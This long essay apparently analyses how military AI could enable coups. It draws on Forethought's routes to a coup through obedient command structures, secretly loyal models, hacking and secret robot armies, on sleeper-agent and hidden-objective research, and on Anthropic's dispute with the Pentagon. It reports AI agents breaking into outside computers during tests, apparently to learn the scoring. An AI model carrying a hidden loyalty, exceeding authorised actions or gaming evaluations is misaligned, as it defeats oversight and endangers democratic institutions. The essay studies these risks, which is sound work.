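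Defections do not explain all of the difference, because soldiers are also more likely to abandon a ruler who is already losing. Soldiers' refusal to obey has also become less reliable, or rulers have become better at preventing it. Chenoweth later found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the decade after 2010.

The Chinese army attacked protesters in Beijing in 1989, but not every commander obeyed orders. On 18 May, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, received a spoken order to take his troops into the capital and enforce martial law. He refused to lead them. In a recording of his court martial, which appeared online in 2025, Xu said he had told his superiors that the protests were a political problem and needed a political solution. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

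When the first troops approached the city on the night of 19 May, residents surrounded and stopped their trucks, gave the soldiers food and argued with them. After a few days the army pulled back. The leadership then assembled a much larger force from many parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, the 38th Group Army advanced from the west under other officers and fired on the crowds in its way. The 28th Group Army let the crowds stop it, and its soldiers abandoned dozens of vehicles. By morning, the army had cleared Tiananmen Square and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

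Neither Xu's refusal nor the 28th's hesitation stopped the operation, because Xu's superiors could replace him and enough other units kept going. If several more commanders had refused at the same time, the rest might have doubted that the order would succeed, as Soviet officers did two years later.

Soldiers can foil a power grab by obeying slowly if the ruler has little time. On 3 December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers moved hesitantly, staff and citizens blocked their way, and within three hours 190 lawmakers had gathered and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it said the Assembly had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police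 acted passively. Machines that carried out the president's order without delay might have emptied the building before the vote.

### Coups without supporters

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take over a country without any human supporters. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. If machines could do all these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to persuade anyone else.

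A machine carries out any coup order its software accepts as valid, even if every general and the whole capital oppose the coup. In Singh's terms, it does not estimate the coup's chance of success. A ruler with such machines could therefore skip the hardest part of a coup, which is changing what thousands of armed people expect one another to do.

The ruler would not need a fully automated army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson told AXRP that it might be enough for 10% of the machines to be loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming military robots to stand still whenever it is unclear who is legally in charge is therefore dangerous, even though it seems cautious, because they would also stand still while a minority loyal to the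 plotter took over.

But automation would also make some coups harder. Rawlings could win over human soldiers with a broadcast, but that would not work on machines that check each order for a valid electronic signature. An ambitious colonel would therefore have less chance of taking over an automated force than a human one. The danger would come from people who are already authorized to give orders, and from those who can change which orders the machines accept. This is why Forethought worries most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

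The argument concerns machines far more capable than those in use today. Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers completely. In April 2025, Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Cost might not be much of an obstacle, since Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1.

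### Four ways to take control of the machines

Forethought describes four ways someone could use military AI to stage a coup. The first three require the country's own armed forces to have already deployed large numbers of fully autonomous machines.

| Route | What the plotter would need | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Command structure that answers to one person | Machines that can replace soldiers, and the power to decide whose orders they follow | Machines that can do the work of infantry and police |
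| Hidden loyalties | The same machines, and AI that can hide its real purpose from military testers | The machines, and any proof that such a loyalty could survive serious testing |
| Hacking | The same machines, and far better hacking skills than the defenders have | The machines; outsiders can hardly tell how large a lead any group has |
| Secret build-up of force | AI that can design weapons, automated factories to make them, and a way to hide both | Factories that can produce an army with almost no workers |

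A command structure that answers to one person requires the fewest technical advances and no secrecy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots must obey the commander-in-chief, and there is pressure to deploy them quickly. The engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never specify which takes priority if the two conflict. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey.

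An automated force with no legal check on its actions would be a small step from current practice. Today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If a government removed the operators without changing the software, nobody would check whether the orders were legal. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a president could do this openly, and that the strategy is so obvious that it wouldn't require brilliant advice from an AI.

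He thinks such a president might first ignore one court ruling, then another, and he does not expect shooting at the start. When protesters gathered, drones would disperse them, which human troops might have refused to do. Opponents would gradually realise that nobody could stop the president. There might never be a night like the one in Seoul, when everyone could see that a coup was under way.

Hidden loyalties would let someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of an AI company, take control of machines that appeared to serve the state. Davidson thinks this route is technically much harder than using an open command structure. An army would use hundreds of AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, and the plotter would have to keep control of them all while contractors and military security staff looked for flaws.

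A hacker would have to break into each kind of robot separately unless they shared software. Suppose an army has three kinds of robot and a hacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each. If their software is unrelated, the chance of breaking into all three is 0.1%. If all three run on the same software and have the same flaw, the chance is 10%. Disabling most of the robots and commanding the rest could be enough for a coup. Forethought accepts that armed forces already have weak computer security, but says that current weapons are not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to produce a coup.

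The secret build-up of force is the most speculative route, since the plotter must create an army that the state does not know about. Davidson suggests that automated factories could produce it under the cover of a military research project. He told AXRP that this depends on accepting the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about very advanced AI. As precedents for small groups gaining power from new weapons, he cited the British Empire, the atomic bomb and the English longbow at Agincourt on the 80,000 Hours podcast. But in each case one country used the weapons against another, and needed many people to make and operate them. He acknowledges that a rapid build-up inside one country that overthrew its own government would be new.

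### Amodei's warning and the figure of 10,000 drones

Dario Amodei makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and he supports giving democracies AI weapons to defend themselves. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks today's autocracies are restrained by limits on how cruel people are willing to be, and that an autocracy with enough AI would lose this restraint.

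Amodei is most worried about China, because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and extensive surveillance. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second and AI companies last, below autocracies that merely have large data centres. Davidson also considers the risk very large in China and Russia, where rulers have already removed most of the obstacles. In those countries, an automated force would mainly make an existing dictatorship harder to overthrow.

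Amodei imagines millions or billions of drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. If a small drone can fly for 30 minutes and then needs an hour to recharge, the state needs three drones to keep one in the air. Following all 340 million Americans would therefore take about a billion drones, roughly 200 times Ukraine's reported production capacity for 2025. But a ruler might need to follow only the people capable of organising resistance. Following 100,000 of them would take 300,000 drones, which Ukraine's factories could build in about three weeks if they could make surveillance drones as fast as they make attack drones.

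The notes to Davidson's interview with 80,000 Hours give a much smaller number, saying that "maybe only 10,000 obedient military drones" could seize power. The only support they give is the phrase "history suggests". The number is probably based on an analogy with past coups, since Forethought points out that some succeeded with a few battalions. A battalion usually has between 300 and 1,000 soldiers, so 10,000 drones would be several for each soldier in such a coup. Nobody appears to have calculated what drones could do against armed opponents.

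Ukraine could reportedly build 10,000 drones in about 18 hours, and neither Ukraine nor Russia has defeated the other with millions of them. So 10,000 drones would plausibly be enough to take over a country only if almost everyone else with a weapon stood aside. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, small forces won in the past because they persuaded other forces not to intervene.

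The notes apply the figure to a force the plotters build themselves, but it fits that case least well. A general who sends three battalions into the capital can plausibly claim to speak for the army, since his soldiers wear its uniform and other officers know him. The owner of 10,000 privately built drones could frighten people in the capital, but soldiers would have little reason to think the rest of the army supported the attack. The figure is more plausible for a president or general who already commands part of the state's forces.

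### Seizing power and keeping it

The technicians who keep an automated force running would restrain a ruler more after a coup than during it. Coups usually last hours or days, and the plotters could charge and arm their machines beforehand. Technicians who refused to work the next morning would be too late to stop the takeover, but they could make it hard for the plotters to hold on to power.

In March 1920, a few thousand right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Most army commanders declined to fight them, so the plotters met the condition Forethought describes. But officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike stopped transport and cut off water and electricity. He gave up after four days.

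Forethought replies that AI workers could replace strikers and disobedient officials. That would require much more than a robot army, because machines would also have to run power stations, railways and government offices. If military robots came first, there could be years when a ruler could take the capital without human soldiers but still needed people to run the country. Workers could still strike during that period, although drones could make strikes much more dangerous to organise.

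Officers who opposed a coup could try to cut the machines off from their commanders. This might stop remotely piloted drones, but autonomous weapons built to withstand jamming could keep carrying out their orders after the officers had shut down the network.

In a partly automated army, human soldiers could fight the machines. In Singh's account, officers give in to a coup partly because they do not want to kill other soldiers, but they could destroy a robot without killing anyone. Players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and loyal soldiers might be as willing to fire on a ruler's machines. A coup by robots could therefore meet more resistance from the army than a coup by the same number of soldiers. Unarmed crowds would be worse off, because they could not hope to win over machines as they might win over troops.

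Civilians can buy or build drones too. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance groups turned commercial drones into bombers and used them to help capture army bases. The army later obtained more drones and jamming equipment, and regained much of the advantage. Cheap drones can evidently help people fight a dictatorship from the countryside for years. They would be less useful in the first hours of a coup in the capital, when opponents have not had time to organise.

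Amodei argues that people could use drones to defend themselves against a government's drones only if they had comparably powerful AI. Even if several countries had equally good AI, each government could still use its own against citizens who had none. His argument depends on how large the gap between the government's AI and everyone else's becomes. If citizens, companies and regional governments could use AI almost as good as the ruler's, they might be able to defend themselves, though they would still need the hardware.

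A ruler or plotter would also have to trust the machines, though the risk of betrayal would deter only those who took it seriously. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that someone who had secretly made an AI loyal to himself would have reason to fear that it was deceiving him too. Davidson replied that the plotter might have tested the AI in ways that outsiders could not. He also argued that a president who wrongly believed an AI was loyal might still carry out the coup, then lose power to the AI.

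### Would machines obey more often than people do?

Replacing soldiers with machines would change little if people already carried out nearly every unlawful order, and people have carried out terrible ones. In July 1942, a German reserve police battalion was ordered to kill the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. According to the historian Christopher Browning, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to take part. Only about a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted at first, and the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

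But examples of obedience come only from cases where someone gave the order. Suppose 100 rulers want to use troops against their parliaments, and the troops would refuse in 80 countries and obey in 20. If the rulers can guess this fairly well, most of the 80 will never try, and historians will find that troops usually obeyed. Refusal will then look unimportant, even though it protected 80 parliaments. Forethought explains the rarity of military coups in mature democracies in much this way: soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal. An automated force could have its greatest effect in these countries, because their soldiers currently protect them the most.

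Machines might also be better than people at refusing orders. Xu went to prison for refusing, and a conscript who refuses to shoot may fear that his own side will shoot him. A robot has no career or family to threaten. If its designers reliably trained it never to fire on unarmed citizens, it would refuse whether or not other robots were likely to. Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a leader insists that they are legal.

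It also gives reasons to doubt that governments would build such machines. Commanders may not want software to decide whether an order is lawful, especially in wartime. Legal experts may disagree during a constitutional crisis. A leader could use advanced AI to word an order so that the machines accepted it as legal. A ruler who controlled the software could also remove the restriction.

Refusal is harder to remove from a human army than from a robot one because many people each decide whether to obey. In Beijing, the leadership replaced one general and still could not get the 28th Group Army through the crowds. A thousand robots with the same software would probably all obey or all refuse. The ruler would have no force to send if they all refused. If they all obeyed, no unit would hesitate and lead others to do the same, and protesters would have no reason to hope the next unit might behave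 differently.

A ruler might find out in advance which of these would happen. Someone who asks a general to join a coup risks exposure, and the general may lie. The Chinese leadership did not learn that Xu would refuse until it gave him the order. But anyone with access to a robot's software could order a simulated version of it to arrest the parliament, then reword the order and repeat the test thousands of times. Forethought notes that a coup would be much less risky for a plotter who could reliably tell which AI systems would support it.

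## Whose orders would the machines obey?

If a president ordered an army of robots to fire on the parliament, whether they fired would depend on who had trained them and who decided which orders they accept. The robots might obey the person at the controls, the head of state, the law, the company that built their software or someone who had secretly tampered with it. They might obey nobody if the software had learned to pursue a goal its makers never intended.

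Several of these influences would probably shape a real machine at once. A company might train it to refuse to commit murder, the army might retrain it to obey officers, and the president's staff might control the list of officers whose signatures it accepts. These influences would conflict if the machine were ordered to fire on a parliament.

### The operator and the head of state

A remotely piloted drone needs someone to steer it, so each pilot would decide whether to take part in an attack, as soldiers do now. The pilot controls the drone through a radio link and a login, and anyone who took over both would control the drone.

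Pilots become less able to stop an attack by refusing orders as each one directs more machines. Suppose that one soldier in ten would obey an order to attack the parliament, and that the president can find out which ones. An attack by 1,000 drones with one pilot each would need 1,000 willing pilots, so the president would have to search among about 10,000 soldiers. If each operator could direct 200 drones, as single soldiers have in demonstrations, the president would need only five operators and could expect to find them among 50 soldiers. A single disloyal operator would also become more dangerous, because he could attack the parliament on his own with 200 drones instead of one.

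Machines without operators need another way to recognise a valid order. The simplest is to copy the chain of command, with the head of state at the top. If the machines obey that person even when the orders are illegal, they have what Forethought calls a singular loyalty, meaning that an AI system openly obeys one person or small group above law and institutions.

Forethought does not expect engineers to build such systems by default, because the public and other officials would watch military and government AI closely. But it points out that even leaders with no plan to seize power have everyday reasons to want obedient machines. In one of its scenarios, a popular president replaces officials throughout the government with AI systems that must put presidential directives first and check only minimally whether those directives are legal. The press objects and officials resign, but the courts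 let the plan go ahead, and the president gains an obedient government without staging a coup.

Machines loyal only to the president would fire on the parliament if he ordered it. It would still matter whether they were loyal to the office or to the person. Software that obeyed the office should stop obeying a president whose term had ended or whom parliament had removed. But someone has to record in the software who holds the office, and if the president's own staff did this, they might never update it after a vote to remove him. Software that obeyed a named person would be worse, because even an undisputed election could not transfer control to the winner.

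American military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath does not mention the president. They must also refuse orders that are clearly unlawful. Engineers could try to build machines to the same standard.

### A machine that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders from anyone. They call agents that would break the law for their principals "AI henchmen".

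The law usually deters crimes by threatening to punish the people who order or commit them. That threat may fail when a head of state has legal immunity or can pardon his helpers, and prison does not deter a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to make sure, before anyone deploys a machine, that it is designed to obey the law. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving them rights.

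Earlier proposals of this kind mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, which is hard with words such as "reasonable" or "necessary". O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI systems can now read laws in ordinary language and reason about how they apply. A developer could train a military system on many examples of lawful and unlawful orders, then test whether it refused unlawful ones it had not seen before.

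Killing lawmakers to stop a vote is a crime in any democracy, so a machine built to obey only lawful orders should refuse to do it. A president who knew this could lie, for example by saying that terrorists had occupied the legislature and were shooting hostages. Soldiers can be deceived too, but they can also look at the building, read the news and phone their families. A machine might have only the information its commanders gave it.

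The hardest case is a constitutional crisis in which the authorities disagree about what is lawful. In September 1993, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, dissolved the parliament by decree. The constitution did not allow this, and the Constitutional Court ruled against him within hours. Parliament voted to remove him and swore in his vice-president, so two men claimed to command the army. On 3 October, armed supporters of the parliament stormed the mayor's office and attacked the television centre. The defence minister, Pavel Grachev, hesitated to use tanks and asked for a written order. Yeltsin signed one, and on 4 October tanks shelled the parliament building. Nearly 150 people died in the fighting, according to the official count.

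A machine built to follow the law could have found legal arguments for both sides. Yeltsin's decree was unconstitutional, but a government may normally use force against an armed uprising. The machine's designers would have had to decide in advance what it should do if the authorities disagreed.

| Rule for a dispute between authorities | Likely result in Moscow in 1993 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
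| Obey the head of state | The machines shell the parliament | Nothing restrains the president |
| Obey the highest court | The machines stop obeying Yeltsin on the first night | A court may take months, and a ruler can arrest or replace its judges |
| Obey neither side | The machines stay in their barracks | A small force that obeys one side can win |
| Never kill or arrest lawmakers or judges, but otherwise carry on | The machines can defend the television centre but not shell the parliament | A ruler can still surround the building and cut off its water and power, as Yeltsin did |

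Banning the machines from killing or arresting lawmakers and judges seems safest, because the machines would not have to decide who was right in a constitutional dispute. They could keep protecting the public while courts, politicians and voters resolved it. The ban would also protect lawmakers who had joined an armed revolt, so a country that adopted it would need human police to arrest them.

Law-following machines would also offer little protection where a ruler can rewrite the law. In March 1933, Germany's Enabling Act allowed Hitler's cabinet to pass laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. A machine that followed German law would have obeyed Hitler's cabinet from then on. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is most useful in countries where courts and legislatures are still independent and rulers would have to break the law to seize power.

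### What a company can train into its models

The company that develops an AI model decides what it will refuse to do, at least at first. Several companies publish the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic calls the rules for its model Claude a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 includes a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control.

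Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Such seizures have needed many people to cooperate, and Claude should think of itself as one of these "many hands", like a soldier who refuses to fire. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the winner to account, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

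Under these rules, Claude should refuse to help attack a parliament. If the people who control Claude engage in extreme misconduct, Anthropic wants it to stop helping and become passive, without deceiving them or sabotaging their work. This makes sense for a company that does not want its software to start fights on its own judgement. In a coup, though, machines that only withdrew would not stop others that obeyed the plotters.

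OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec*, also forbid its models to help with severe harms such as war crimes, persecution and mass surveillance. Such documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but models may not always behave that way, and the documents may not cover every model. Anthropic says its constitution is for its general-access models and that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, is a specialised model, so the constitution may not fully describe how it would respond to such an order.

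### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over whether a company should be able to limit what an army does with its AI reached the American courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed some uses that the public terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

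In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to include such a clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

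Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, though that would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

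Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

On 27 August, Lin struck down the wider bans and the designation under the first law. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.

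The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic also cannot see what military users ask Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating a contract with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

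In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That designation rests on a 2018 law whose broader definition covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation even if the motive is good, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The court also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's public statements.

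Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it in the law do. Otherwise, she wrote, a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

Both rulings stand, because they concern different laws. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, although the two courts disagree about whether the government retaliated. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

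On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

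### Who should set the limits?

Lin considered Anthropic's control over a model after delivery, when it had none, while the D.C. Circuit considered its control beforehand, when the company decides what the model will refuse. A company can therefore influence a weapon without a back door, and it gets another chance to do so whenever the army buys a new model. But a trained refusal gives the company only a veto, so it could stop a machine from attacking a parliament but could not order the attack.

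It is unclear whether Anthropic applied even this power to the two disputed uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the Pentagon's usage terms as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. In that case, the government cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control in 2025, but those came from the commercial version of Claude.

The best argument for the government is that Americans can vote out a president who misuses the army, but not the head of an AI company. According to Michael's statement to the California court, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, a company executive could have decided whether a military operation went ahead. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage terms,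 and Amodei has said that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports. Even so, a commander would worry about having to phone a company for an exception in an emergency.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that companies may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders would not know whether the system would work when they needed it.

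A clause allowing "all lawful uses" lets the government set its own limits, because its lawyers decide first what is lawful. The Obama administration's lawyers decided that months of bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities". A president who attacked a parliament would surely also have a legal opinion defending the attack. Although the clause would not authorise an unlawful attack, it would not prevent the machines from carrying one out.

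Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon could already avoid a supplier's conditions in the ordinary way, by buying from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

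The democratic argument is strong against a company that tries to direct military operations, but much weaker against one that declines to sell a product for certain uses. If a government can severely punish a company for declining, other suppliers have a reason to leave out safeguards, including any that would stop a machine from helping with a coup.

Still, the dispute suggests that one company's refusal is a weak safeguard. MeriTalk reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon had, according to Michael, completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers and was deploying OpenAI and Google systems on classified networks. The refusal changed the Pentagon's supplier without limiting what the Pentagon could do. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons could also weaken as the models improve, because it rested on Claude's unreliability.

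### A hidden master

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. Someone with access to the system's training would have to put it there. That could be a foreign spy or a government official, but Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk, especially once AI systems have replaced most of their engineers. A chief executive could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and no employee would need to know. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them ran an army's robots.

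If a president ordered a secretly loyal machine to fire on the parliament, the machine would do whatever suited its hidden master. It might refuse and appear law-abiding, then attack the parliament a year later without any order that others could see.

Researchers have built simpler versions of this threat. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally except in particular circumstances, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the one that failed was the only one that could not examine the model's internal workings or its training data.

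*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could study only a model's responses mostly missed a narrow secret loyalty, while checks of the training data could reveal signs of it.

Testing a machine's responses may not be enough to reveal a secret loyalty. If the loyalty affects the machine's behaviour in only one situation in a million, testers who try 10,000 situations at random have about a 1% chance of seeing it. They would have a better chance if they could guess who the master was and what he wanted, but there are many possible masters.

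According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's tests of Claude compare its responses with those of people and other models. Such tests are good for checking whether a model does its job well, but the experiments suggest that they could miss a secret loyalty. In his memo, Michael worried that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He had no evidence that it did, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. His worry therefore also applies to the models that replaced Claude.

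A secretly loyal army is still speculative. In all these experiments, the researchers created the hidden behaviour themselves, in models that produced text and controlled no weapons. Nobody has publicly shown that a loyalty could pass unnoticed from one generation of AI to the next. The loyalty would also have to survive retraining by the army and its contractors, and the machines would have to recognise the right moment to act. The detection results are less speculative, because an army that buys a finished model today already has to decide how much of the model's training to inspect.

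### Machines that serve nobody

Even without tampering, a machine can end up pursuing a goal that nobody chose. Developers train an AI model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so the model may learn a goal that scores well in training but differs from the one they wanted.

A parliament's robot guards could attack its members without being ordered to. Suppose their training rewards them for stopping intruders, and almost everyone who climbs the fence in training is an intruder. On the night of South Korea's martial law in 2024, some lawmakers had to climb the National Assembly's fence to get in and vote. Robot guards trained this way might have attacked those lawmakers, even though their designers had meant them to protect the Assembly.

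In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Anthropic's cases happened in misconfigured tests, so they may be better evidence of confusion than of disobedience.

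None of these agents controlled weapons, and the tests had asked them to attack computers. A military robot would have a narrower job, and an army would presumably test it for longer. But the incidents show that agents from two leading developers did things no one had authorised, and that many agents can do so together. Neither a president nor a parliament could be sure that such machines would fire on the parliament if ordered to, or that they would hold fire without an order.

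Such failures would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If robots attacked a parliament and investigators found no order in the records, the machines might have malfunctioned or secretly followed someone else's orders, or the president might have given the order and had it deleted. A president who did this could blame the software, and after the incidents of 2026 many people would find that believable.

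## Would rulers who depend on fewer people fight more wars abroad?

Robots could make a ruler's wars cheaper and reduce the number of people who can punish the ruler for starting them. That reduction might lead to more wars, depending on what the people who lost this power wanted from the ruler and whether they could have removed him.

### Dividing the spoils

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, explains what rulers do by the number of people they have to please. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. It may be close to half the voters in a democracy, or a few generals, police chiefs and businessmen in a dictatorship.

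Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, argue that a leader with a small coalition mainly gives its members private rewards, such as cash, jobs and contracts. A leader with a large coalition cannot afford to bribe all its members, so he relies more on policies that benefit the whole country.

Suppose a war would bring in $100 million for the ruler to divide among the winning coalition. It would also cost every citizen $15,000 through taxes, damage and the risk of losing a relative. These figures are invented.

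| | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each supporter's share of the spoils | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Cost of the war to each supporter | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Result for each supporter | Gain of $9,985,000 | Loss of $5,000 |

The ten supporters would want the war even if it ruined the rest of the country. The 10,000 would oppose it, but robots could change their minds in two ways. If robots cut the cost to $5,000 each, every supporter would come out $5,000 ahead. If the ruler instead replaced half of his supporters with machines, the other 5,000 would receive $20,000 each and also come out $5,000 ahead. The ten had almost nothing to lose even without robots, so robots would hardly affect their view.

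A ruler may not have to share much of the spoils. Suppose they come to $100 million and he chooses his ten supporters from 1,000 candidates. If a rival took over, each supporter would have only a 1% chance of being chosen again and getting a $10 million share. That chance is worth $100,000 on average, so the ruler can keep his supporters loyal by paying each slightly more than that. This costs him about $1 million and leaves about $99 million for his own projects, which could include another war. A ruler whose machines did his supporters' work could keep even more.

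In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues apply the theory to war. They argue that defeat is more likely to remove democratic leaders from office than dictators, so democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win and put extra resources into winning them. A dictator can survive a failed war if he keeps paying his supporters, and spending on the war leaves him less money to pay them. On this account, a ruler who came to depend on fewer people would take on riskier wars but put less effort into them.

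An automated force might remove the dictator's reason to hold back, because the same robots could protect him at home and fight abroad. He would then not have to choose between paying his supporters and arming his country. This is an inference from the theory, which assumes that a ruler needs some human supporters.

Voters would still decide whether an elected president stayed in office after the army bought robots, so the president's winning coalition would shrink only if the president used the robots to ignore or rig elections. The theory therefore suggests that automation would first affect countries where the winning coalition consists mainly of people who control armed men.

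### Who can remove the ruler?

A small winning coalition can restrain a ruler if its members dislike war and can remove him. In October 1964, for example, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership forced him to retire, partly because they thought he had taken reckless risks abroad, including in the Cuban missile crisis.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared types of dictatorship in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). She found that civilian dictatorships were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies if powerful elites, such as a party leadership, could hold the leader to account. Military juntas also have elites who can remove a leader, but these are officers, who tend to be readier than civilians to use force. In personalist dictatorships, one person controls appointments and the security services, so nobody can reliably restrain or remove a belligerent leader.

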